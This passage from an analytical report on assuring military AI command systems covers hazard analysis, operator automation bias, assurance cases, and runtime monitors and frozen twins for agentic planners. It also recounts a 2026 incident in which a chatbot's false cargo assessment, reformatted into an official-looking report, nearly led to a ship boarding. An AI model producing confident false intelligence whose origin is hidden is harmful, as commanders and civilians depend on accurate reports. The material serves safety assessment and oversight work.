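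The US Navy's work began earlier and stayed closer to MIL-STD-882E. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) describes an invented system in which a mission planner sends two robots to deliver hazardous packages to one person at the same time. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The robots follow waypoints and then switch to an image-recognition "seeker", so they resemble a pair of guided weapons.

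They found no gap in the standard's procedure for deciding which functions matter for safety, because neither the severity of a mishap nor the software's degree of control depends on whether the software was trained. They did find a gap in the work the standard then requires. For the most critical functions, that work includes analyzing the code, which they consider probably impossible to complete for a learned function. They also treat category 3 as the lowest level of control available to software that provides safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. This supports the stricter reading of the standard, which rules out category 4 for the headquarters' planning program.

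Under the first of their six recommendations, a function counts as AI if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the cases it will meet. Developers must then justify using machine learning at all. If they already know every input and the right output for it, they should write ordinary code. They must also explain why the function needs to act without a check by a person or by conventional software. The other recommendations structure the detailed analysis and add questions about the training data, including whether it prepares the function for corrupted messages from other parts of the system.

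These questions would help with the white vans. The advice to insert a human check is weaker, because the check can lower the required level of analysis without changing the learned function. A human check helps only to the extent that the person can catch the error.

The safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command has proposed adding STPA to the standard's eight-step process, as Mutuel explains in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*. At present, separate specialists handle hardware, software, cybersecurity, human factors and survival under enemy fire. With STPA, they would all work from one control structure, and the scenarios would yield both requirements and test cases. The stakeholders in the Army's example include commanders, aircrew, maintenance staff, ground troops and noncombatants. They do not include the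 enemy, which the example treats as a threat and whose losses it does not count.

According to Mutuel, analysts who applied this approach to the Army's plans for future helicopters and the drones they launch found that some interfaces between the systems were missing. This is the most practical of the four results because it concerns equipment the Army intended to build. However, Mutuel doesn't say in the slides how many interfaces were missing or whether another method would have found them. The evidence in all four cases comes from worked examples, and nobody has yet shown that a command system analysed in this way harms fewer people.

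### Has AI safety ignored this tradition?

Dobbe, along with Kroll and colleagues, thinks that AI researchers are repeating a mistake that safety engineers learned to avoid decades ago. Dobbe's 2022 chapter goes through seven of Leveson's lessons. The first is that a highly reliable component is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. He returned to this point in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments. That report defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this describes reliability, and that nobody can set a safety goal for a model without knowing where people will use it.

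In Dobbe's example, pilots fly safely with unreliable weather forecasts because they get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms and that simpler models may be better where lives are at stake.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll, who co-wrote the Naval Postgraduate School study with Berzins, and his colleagues argue that developers treat scores such as AUC as evidence of safety. AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a model separates two classes, such as military and civilian vehicles. The paper draws six lessons from past disasters: organisations underestimate risk, reward the wrong behaviour, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators.

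Two of their cases bear on military software. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and two aircraft crashed. A contractor could make the same argument about a ranking program that did well in a previous campaign. During the Cold War, the US Navy cut short an overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion* to return it to service, leaving out safety-critical work, and later lost the submarine. In both cases, the organisation had reason to hurry, as an army at war does.

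Kroll and colleagues chose these cases because they ended badly. Other organisations have surely rushed and suppressed bad news without a disaster, so the cases can't show how much each habit raises the risk. But they do show that an analysis of the software alone would have missed much of what went wrong.

The charge of neglect also needs qualifying. Dobbe acknowledges that the International AI Safety Report recommends system safety approaches, though not in its summary, and Barrett and colleagues come from the AI safety community. The Navy and Army work shows that US military safety engineers have been trying to bring AI into their discipline since at least 2021. The criticism fits the developers of general-purpose models better than it fits military safety offices. But those offices depend on the developers' evidence when a contractor builds a planning program on such a model, and they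 can learn little from a good benchmark score about how the model will behave in a headquarters.

### Probabilities, analysts and open-ended behaviour

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, whereas MIL-STD-882E requires a risk level before an official can accept the risk. A program manager with two hundred scenarios and money to address thirty needs some way to choose which ones. Dobbe, following Leveson, argues that probabilities aren't always the best way to understand risk, and that a low probability guarantees nothing. It is more useful to state what the system must never do and make sure that something enforces it. Kroll and colleagues write that organisations often accept a manufacturer's low failure figures for individual components, multiply them together and gain a false sense of control.

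This argument is convincing when a constraint has little downside. Nobody needs a probability to justify showing the time of the last sighting beside each target. The two-minute rule is harder to judge, because it will save some civilians but also let some rocket launchers escape and fire on friendly troops. Weighing L1 against L3 requires at least a rough estimate of how often each would happen, which has to come from exercises and combat records. Testers can use STPA to decide that an exercise should include a queue of waiting plans, then run the exercise to measure how old the information usually is when the guns fire.

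The quality of an analysis also depends on who does it, and this is true of fault trees too. Mutuel attributes success to the complexity of the problem and the choice of team. STPA's four types of unsafe action at least help a reviewer spot some omissions, such as a failure to consider what happens if an order comes too late. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that the method can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. None of these studies had two teams analyse the same system independently, so it is unclear how far two teams' results would agree.

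Using a checklist doesn't make up for leaving out a relevant point of view. Dobbe warns that these methods can reinforce existing power relationships, and he wants vulnerable people to take part. Civilians in a war zone could rarely attend a contractor's workshop, so someone would have to represent them. Kroll and colleagues caution that a person who merely plays devil's advocate has little effect. Critics need independence, access to information and influence over the decision.

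The hardest problem is that nobody can list everything a model might learn. Analysts don't need to for the ranking program, because it can only change the order of a list. They can examine the harmful orderings and put a separate safeguard behind each. A rule that sends every possible medical vehicle to a second sensor works whether the error came from old data, a poor proxy or an unforeseen cause. The safeguard must not share the program's weaknesses, because if it relies on the same classifier to recognise medical vehicles, it will miss the same vans.

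An agentic planner makes this much harder because it can devise new actions and connect to new tools, so the control structure that analysts drew may be wrong within months. Dobbe accepts that AI's flexibility makes process models and control structures difficult to design, and that no one should expect these methods to be straightforward to apply. Engineers can restrict the planner to a fixed set of actions and connections and repeat the analysis before adding more, but the planner then loses some of the flexibility that made it attractive. If they can't find a control structure that keeps the planner within its constraints, Barrett and colleagues would count that as a useful result, because designers would then know not to build the system.

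## Can the human operator be counted as a safeguard?

If engineers can't list everything a planning program might do, the officer who approves its plans becomes one of the few safeguards left. The software control categories in MIL-STD-882E can count such a person as a safeguard, and many governments treat human judgement over the use of force as a legal requirement. But the officer's approval protects people only if the officer would notice a bad plan.

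Richard and colleagues call this assumption **supervisability**, the last of the eight they found behind existing test methods. To supervise a system, an operator must know its current state, what it will probably do next and where its competence ends. The operator must also understand the situation outside the system and have the authority and time to intervene before harm follows. Richard and colleagues didn't assess whether testers can establish these conditions for agentic systems. That would take experiments with people and a stable baseline of the system's performance, because testers can't tell whether an officer trusts a program too much without knowing how often it is right.

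### How supervision wears away

An officer can't find a trained model's reasons in its code, and techniques for explaining its outputs often give only a partial account. The officer may instead rely on experience of how people make mistakes, which is a poor guide to a model's errors. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe a language model that was asked about a surgeon whom the question identified as a boy's father. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because its training text contained many versions of a riddle with that answer. Anyone who reads the question can spot that mistake, but in a headquarters the same mechanism could cause a model to report an unusual convoy as the familiar pattern it most resembles, and the report would look routine.

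A good mental model of the system also goes out of date when retraining or an agentic planner's memory changes how the system behaves. Richard and colleagues conclude that operators need continuous updates and support, not just one round of training.

Officers become less aware of the situation when software takes over the work that used to inform them. An officer who merges reports by hand learns, for example, that a bridge is marked as intact because one patrol glimpsed it at dusk. When a fusion program merges them, the officer sees a symbol and a confidence score. In the research that Richard and colleagues review, more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but it leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. People also pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right, so an officer is more likely to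 miss its rare errors.

The officer's authority can be smaller than it appears. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists six dimensions of human control, including the freedom to choose from all possible courses of action. The officer in the hypothetical headquarters can reject any of the ten targets on the screen but can't choose one that isn't shown. The paper also discusses "nominal" control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little power over the outcome.

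The more decisions a command system produces, the less authority and time officers have to intervene. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that reallocates tasks whenever a unit's status changes. How much each officer has to monitor depends on how fast the system issues new assignments, not on the size of the staff, and officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is most intense. If they approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Studies of people who supervise remote vehicles and similar equipment consistently find that the time available is one of the strongest predictors of a successful intervention, and often matters more than experience.

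### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

These problems predate machine learning. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which compared the crew's statements with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route with a civilian transponder code. But one operator had reported a military code, and others then reported a descent that the recordings don't show. The inquiry suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds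 between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him didn't display altitude, so he depended on others to report it. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries with human operators shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board also found several other causes, including a probable fault in the Tornado's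 identification equipment.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced few missiles and some 41,000 friendly aircraft flights. With so many flights, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

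The Patriot crew believed a false threat that their system had shown, so telling operators to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado. It wouldn't have helped the airliner, because the *Vincennes* crew believed a threat that their system had not shown. Both crews lacked an accurate picture and the time to check it.

### What experiments have measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges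 contradicted, its users made the wrong choice about 65% of the time.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of images, each marked as an enemy or an ally, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. They couldn't look at the marked image again, as an officer with access to the original drone video could, so some of this deference may have been a reasonable response to an uncertain memory.

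Operators' knowledge of AI may also affect how much they rely on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave officers more trusting of AI than if they had taken no course.

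Newer studies suggest that chatbots have similar effects. According to Defense One (2026), a January study from the Wharton School found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and a February paper from Princeton found that flattering chatbots give users false confidence. In the Wharton study, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave let people consult a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles, and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Compared with working alone, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

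None of these participants were staff officers working with a command system they knew well. Professionals may check more carefully because lives depend on it, or less carefully because they have seen the system be right many times. The Air Force's DASH experiments did use serving battle managers, but the public accounts don't include how many of the tools' bad options they caught. The other experiments are strong evidence that people miss errors they have the information to catch, but they don't show how often staff officers would miss them, which a hazard analysis of the headquarters would need.

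### A workload calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one officer at the headquarters works a 12-hour shift and reviews every recommendation, and 5% of the recommendations are wrong. On a quiet day, the officer catches 80% of the errors. On a busy day, the software produces five times as many recommendations and the officer catches only 30%. The last column shows the same busy day with five officers who split the recommendations and each catch 80% of the errors in their share.

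| | Quiet day, one officer | Busy day, one officer | Busy day, five officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Time for each | 3.6 minutes | 43 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 15 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 35 | 10 |

The software is equally accurate on both days, but 17.5 times as many errors get through on the busy day. The higher volume alone would increase the number fivefold, from 2 to 10. The lower catch rate multiplies it by another 3.5, because the officer misses 70% of the errors instead of 20%.

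The busy day's volume is realistic for a large campaign. Air Force Times cites a *Washington Post* report that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Many people would have shared that work, and nobody has published how much time each had per target. Adding reviewers also requires trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Maven project, said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He said he could barely find people for the job in 2017.

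### The Chinese ship

A recent near miss shows how an error can pass one person and still be caught by others. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military already had aircraft in the air, and according to *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (Israel National News), four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it.

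An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated it as accurate. The formatting may have done as much damage as the original error, because it removed any sign that a chatbot had reached the conclusion.

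Accounts differ on how the chatbot got its evidence. Israel National News reports that the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied both. The difference matters for the analyst's role as a safeguard. The analyst could have compared the answer with material they had selected themselves, but might not have known what to check if the chatbot had chosen it.

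Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and stopped the operation. So people other than the analyst caught the problem by going back to the underlying evidence. The reports don't explain what prompted them to do so, and TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that there is no information on what verification took place earlier. If the procedure for boarding a foreign ship always requires such a review, an assessor could give the review some credit as a safeguard. But if it happened only because one official was suspicious, the next false report might get through.

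The whole account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that one of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and that several said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. This case became known because someone caught the error, so it is weak evidence of how often people catch such errors.

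The chatbot also falls outside the usual boundary of an assessment. *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, a Daily Caller News Foundation article in The Western Journal, reports that Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told the foundation the chatbot wasn't necessarily designed for targeting. A safety assessment of the headquarters would cover its fusion, ranking and planning programs. It could easily miss a chatbot that an analyst in another command had used to write one of the reports those programs process.

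In another case from the same war, no check worked in time. A US strike on 28 February hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 157 people, about 123 of them children, according to UN investigators cited by The Western Journal. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. Bloomberg later reported, according to The Western Journal, that Pentagon investigators had found outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven. These explanations are compatible. If people relied on the software when they should have checked, they made a mistake that an assessment of the whole system should have anticipated.

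### The case for the operator

People do catch errors, including false warnings of nuclear attack. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launch and that he didn't fully trust the new system. He understood both the enemy and the machine, and he had a second source of information and enough time to use what he knew. The officers who recognised NORAD's false alarm in 1979 also had sensors they could check.

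Designers can create some of these conditions. The screen can show each report's age and source, and one click could open the original video. The research reviewed by Richard and colleagues suggests that greater transparency tends to improve awareness and how accurately people use automation, although some designs add mental work. Explanations are less dependable, and can increase overreliance if they are hard to follow or merely make a recommendation sound more plausible.

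Training helps more when people experience failures than when instructors only warn about them. In a small 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

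Limits on workload may be the most reliable measure. In the invented example, sharing the busy day among five officers reduces the errors that get through from 35 to 10. A commander who doesn't have five officers could limit the number of recommendations and let the rest wait, though some targets would be out of date by the time anyone reviewed them. Where real-time supervision isn't feasible, Boardman and McNeish suggest that people exercise control in advance, for example by restricting where and for how long a system is used and setting conditions under which it must abort. Those limits work even when the officer is tired, but someone has to foresee the situations they must cover.

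### What would earn credit in an assessment

Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations, and why. Rejection rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. On the busy day in the example, the officer catches 15 errors. If the officer rejects nothing else, the rejection rate is 1.5%. If a better program made 19 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the officer caught 80% of them, the rejection rate would still be about 1.5%, but only about four errors would get through instead of 35.

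To tell these cases apart, testers need to know which recommendations were wrong. They can plant errors and count how many the officer catches. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. In a headquarters, planted errors belong in exercises and replays, because a false target in a live system could become a real strike.

The statistics of clean test records also apply to people, so officers who catch all 30 planted errors in a test could still miss up to about 10% of errors. If they catch 24 of the 30 (80%), their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. A result from one alert officer on one morning is also weak evidence of how well the rest of the staff catch errors.

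Testers should also plant errors about as rarely as they occur in service. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A test full of errors will therefore overstate how well the officer catches them in service. At a realistic error rate of 1%, testers need 3,000 recommendations to present 30 errors, which would take an officer 15 days at 200 a day.

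A useful test would record several other things:

- how many correct recommendations officers reject, since an officer who rejects everything catches every error
- how long each review takes, and how the catch rate changes as the workload rises
- whether officers consult a source that doesn't depend on the program's own map
- how well a comparable staff does without the software, because people working alone also misidentify targets

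The planted errors need to include the kinds that hazard analysis has identified, such as a van carrying wounded people or a friendly vehicle in the wrong position. An officer might catch nearly all the impossible fuel plans but none of the misplaced vehicles, and averaging the two rates would hide the more dangerous weakness.

An assessor who has results like these could count the officer as a safeguard that catches a measured share of a specific type of error, up to a stated number of recommendations per shift. If no such results exist, it is more cautious to assess the software as if nobody were checking it. The assessor should also stop relying on the measured rate when the contractor retrains the ranking program, because the officers learned to catch the old version's mistakes.

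## What would a sound safety argument for a learned command system contain?

Suppose a test shows that officers at the hypothetical headquarters catch 80% of planted errors. This result supports a claim about safety only if there are good reasons to expect similar officers, software and errors in the war. Those reasons form the argument of an assurance case. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of the case for agentic systems. A tester can still write a clear claim about such a system and run a careful test, but it is harder to show that the test result supports the claim.

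Test evidence always comes from one version of a system, under certain conditions, in a sample of situations and with certain measures. All four have to match the system in service and the claim made about it. Otherwise, a safety case could report every test accurately and still be wrong about how safe the system is in war. At the headquarters, all four could fail to match at once. The contractor may have retrained the ranking program since the test, the exercise may have had no jamming, its scenarios may all have taken place in farmland, and the testers may have counted how many plans officers approved when the claim is about harm to civilians.

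Richard and colleagues therefore replace the broad claim that a system is safe with ten narrower claims, which address the assumptions about specification, stability and composition that agentic behaviour weakens. These claims don't cover the supervising officer, so the safety argument needs separate evidence about that officer.

| Group | What the case claims | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
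| Specification | **Mission envelope:** commanders rely on the system only for a stated role and context | In use for automated driving, untried in command |
| | **Correct trajectories:** testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if its final answer looks fine | Early benchmarks, with unreliable automated judges |
| | **Executable constraints:** software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | Working tools, tested in few settings |
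| Stability | **Discrimination:** testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs are practical now; monitors are experimental |
| | **Diagnosis:** testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was warranted | Logging and replay exist; few systems record where memories came from |
| | **Correction:** an authorised correction reaches everything that depends on it in time | Mostly proposals |
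| Composition | **Composition:** testers have established confidence in the assembled system, not just in its parts | Some test software, no common public protocol for attacking assembled systems |
| | **Interfaces:** testers can observe and describe what the agents send each other | Early attack experiments and emerging protocols |
| | **Attribution and propagation:** testers can trace a failure to its origin and follow how errors spread | An old engineering technique in a new setting |
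| | **Emergence:** testers can detect capabilities or goals that appear only in the assembly | Proposed measures with unvalidated thresholds |

Many of these methods appear only in preprints, and nobody has validated them under command conditions. The list is most useful for showing which parts of a proposed safety case already have some support and which rest on research that may not succeed.

### Limits on what the system may do

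A mission envelope is the declared range of roles and conditions in which staff may use a system and for which its safety evidence holds. Developers of automated cars similarly state the weather, roads and speeds a car can handle, and draw test scenarios from that range. Testers can then report how much of the envelope they have covered.

For the headquarters, the envelope might let the planning program propose drone routes and artillery strikes for one division in one region, provided that at least three drones are working and the no-strike list is less than an hour old. Moving units between divisions would be outside it. Richard and colleagues caution that war is harder to describe in advance than road traffic, and that the enemy is trying to create conditions that the description does not cover. If the division has four drones, the enemy can push the program outside its envelope by shooting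 down two. The staff then need a way to notice that this has happened and a fallback they have practised.

Inside the envelope, testers still have to recognise bad plans. When a task has no correct answer, they can run it twice, with and without one component, and see where the logs differ. This shows what the component changed but not which run was better. The evidence Richard and colleagues review suggests that testers can improve their standards for particular kinds of error, but it does not suggest that anyone can fully specify good reasoning about an open-ended mission.

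Executable constraints avoid part of this problem because they apply to actions, which are easier to define than good judgement. A checking program examines the model's output before it becomes a command to other software, and blocks any command that breaks a rule. For the planning program, one rule could be that in the two hours before the main attack, nobody may reassign a unit screening it without the commander's signature. The checker can apply this rule without evaluating the plan, because it needs only the unit's current task, the time of the attack and the signature.

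Before deployment, engineers can use formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) to verify the policy that defines permitted actions. During operation, the checker compares each proposed action with that policy, which is much faster than constructing a new proof. Some properties can't be guaranteed every time because the system's behaviour varies. For these, a "behavioural contract" specifies the minimum probability that the system will comply.

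These rules have three weaknesses. An instruction such as "protect the main attack" is too vague to check, so engineers have to translate it into precise conditions and may leave some out. The checker also depends on accurate data, including the no-strike list. Finally, it can only block harmful actions, not add necessary ones that the plan lacks. If the planning program fails to move a patrol out of a wood that the artillery is about to shell, the checker will catch this only if a rule makes the patrol's position a condition for firing.

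### Detecting and correcting changes in behaviour

To tell whether a system has changed, testers first need to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. They run the same task many times with the same model version, settings, tools and initial memory, then record the spread of results.

Suppose the planning program leaves a flank unwatched in 4 of 50 baseline runs, and in 7 of 50 when testers repeat the task a month later. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large. If the counts were 40 and 70 out of 500, chance would produce such a gap only a few times in a thousand, so testers would have good reason to think the program had changed. They would also need separate baselines for different kinds of scenario, because the average can stay steady even if the program gets better in daytime scenarios and much worse in night ones.

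In service, a monitor can track which tools the program uses, in what order and how often, and raise an alarm when the pattern moves away from the baseline. Some monitors keep updating the baseline so that normal changes in the war don't set off constant alarms. But if the share of plans with an unwatched flank rises by one percentage point a week, a monitor that compares each week with the last may never raise an alarm, even though the share would be 26 points higher after half a year. Richard and colleagues therefore advise pairing a monitor that updates its baseline with a fixed, validated reference.

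One fixed reference is a **frozen twin**, a copy of the system exactly as testers approved it, including its initial memory. Staff periodically give it a sample of live inputs and compare its plans with those of the fielded system. Suppose the twin's plan sends supplies by the eastern road and the fielded system's plan avoids it. The fielded system's memory may contain a correct report that a bridge is down, or it may contain a false report. The comparison can show only that accumulated memory has changed the plan, not whether the change is right.

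Diagnosis means finding out why the planner's behaviour changed. A log shows which memories, tools and messages the planner used, but not which of them caused the change. Testers can replay a run with its recorded inputs, removing one memory at a time to see which removal restores the original plan. This works best if the system labelled each memory with its source when storing it, which few systems do. Even after a full diagnosis, someone with military judgement has to decide whether the new behaviour is a sensible adaptation.

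Corrections can also fail to spread. For example, a patrol might report a destroyed bridge. The supply program then writes a summary saying that the eastern route is closed, and the strike program relies on that summary. Two hours later the patrol says it named the wrong bridge, and an officer corrects the original entry. If the summary isn't updated too, the next plan may still avoid the eastern route. Testers could plant such a correction and measure how long every dependent estimate takes to change. Restoring an earlier snapshot of the memory would remove the error, but it would also remove everything the system had learned since and would not undo any orders already sent because of the error.

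### Testing the agents together

When several agents work together, the way they are connected also needs testing. Richard and colleagues cite studies that found the framework connecting the agents affects performance about as much as the choice of model does.

Suppose engineers have five design choices, such as the model and the order in which agents report, with four options each. That gives 4^5 = 1,024 possible arrangements. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of options at least once with a well-chosen set of 16. This saves a great deal of work if failures come from one or two choices acting together. Nobody has shown that failures in agentic systems follow this pattern, and all 16 tests could miss a failure that needs three particular options.

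Testers can examine the interfaces by altering the messages between agents, for example by dropping a unit's name or changing "by Thursday" to "from Thursday", and measuring the effect on the plan. They can also plant a known error and trace how it spreads. A published list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail gives them errors to test. Developers can also put a checking agent at each handover. It would probably catch a negative fuel figure, but might well accept a plausible but wrong one.

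Emergent behaviour is the hardest thing for a safety argument to cover because testers don't know what they are looking for. One proposal is to score a group of agents on 12 measures, including how consistently they respond and how they coordinate, and to treat deterioration as a warning. The right threshold for an alarm is unknown, so a safety argument can't yet support the claim that staff will recognise emergent behaviour, only that they are watching for it.

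Richard and colleagues quote a 2025 report in which Reid and others say that a collection of safe agents may not be a safe collection. Approval of the assembled system should therefore lapse when an agent joins or leaves. If a contractor replaces the supply program, for example, a good test of the new program alone isn't enough to show that the whole system is still safe.

### Staged fielding and evidence that expires

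Some evidence can come only from use, so the decision to field a system becomes a continuing one. In staged fielding, an authority gives the system a small role first and extends the role as evidence accumulates. The headquarters could go through four stages:

1. The planning program runs on live data, but the staff don't see its plans. Testers compare them with what the staff ordered.
2. One headquarters in a quiet sector uses it for drone routes only.
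3. The same headquarters uses it for strikes, and a second officer reviews every plan.
4. Other headquarters receive it one at a time.

The first stage is safe but leaves a lot untested. The staff decide where the drones go, so the program is never tested on the gaps its own choices would have created, and no officer comes under pressure to approve its plans. A month without problems at this stage is a reason to begin the second stage but not to skip to the fourth, though commanders may well want to skip ahead during a war.

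Even good evidence about a system goes out of date. Richard and colleagues propose that any uncertainty that testing can't remove should have defined expiry conditions and an assigned owner. For the headquarters, approval could end on a fixed date, after a declared change such as a new model version, or after a measured change such as one that triggers the monitor's alarm. The last condition matters most for a system with memory, because it can change without a new version.

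Other industries have ways to avoid a full retest every week. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers submit a plan for a limited range of future modifications and make them once the plan is approved. The headquarters' contractor could get similar approval to retrain the ranking program on new vehicle images, provided each new version passed stated tests. A change to what the program tries to predict would need a new safety case.

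The owner has to be a named person with the authority to restrict the system and the staff to retest it. Otherwise, the expiry date will probably arrive during an operation, and someone will extend it because switching the system off seems more dangerous. The owner can prepare a smaller approved role for that situation, such as showing the map without target recommendations. For Richard and colleagues, one of the main open questions is still how large a change should trigger a retest or a withdrawal.

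### What existing templates offer

Engineers can use existing templates to structure a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the London safety consultancy Adelard, wrote a set for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. The worked example is an autonomous vehicle.

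The templates break a vague claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly support or refute each. Every step needs a **side claim** that justifies it. If engineers replace "the ranking program is safe" with "the ranking program meets these twelve requirements", the side claim is that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. At the headquarters, this would probably be harder to defend than the claim that the program meets any one of the requirements.

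The most useful feature for a command system is the **defeater**, a recorded reason to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a report that the program ranked an ambulance third last week. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that the testers used recordings from another season. Engineers add defeaters to the case and answer them with new evidence or a narrower claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that calculating how much confidence remains is still a research topic, so reviewers will often have to judge whether a doubt still matters.

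The monitor template surrounds the learned component with guards that check its environment, health and behaviour, and trigger a recovery action when a check fails. This suits a vehicle, which can often slow down or stop, better than a division under attack. A guard must also be able to recognise bad behaviour, and a poor plan of attack is harder to define than an obstacle in a vehicle's path.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method that covers the learned component in more detail. It provides patterns for the safety case and a process for producing its evidence alongside the software. In the six stages of this process, developers define the component's role, derive its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and integrate it into the larger system.

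*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system and counts 34 resulting pieces of safety evidence. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS assumes offline supervised learning, which ends before the system enters use, and always bases safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. This suits a pedestrian detector because the braking system determines how far away the detector must recognise a person, and people who label the images can usually tell whether a person is there.

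The headquarters' fusion program is similar enough for AMLAS to work reasonably well. The ranking program fits less well because its labels are officers' choices, including their mistakes. The planning program fits worst because it has no set of correct plans to learn from and, if it became agentic, its memory would keep changing its behaviour after deployment. Both sets of guidance are still good sources for the parts of a case that concern sensors and data, but neither can supply the definition of a safe plan.

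### A fragment of a case for the headquarters

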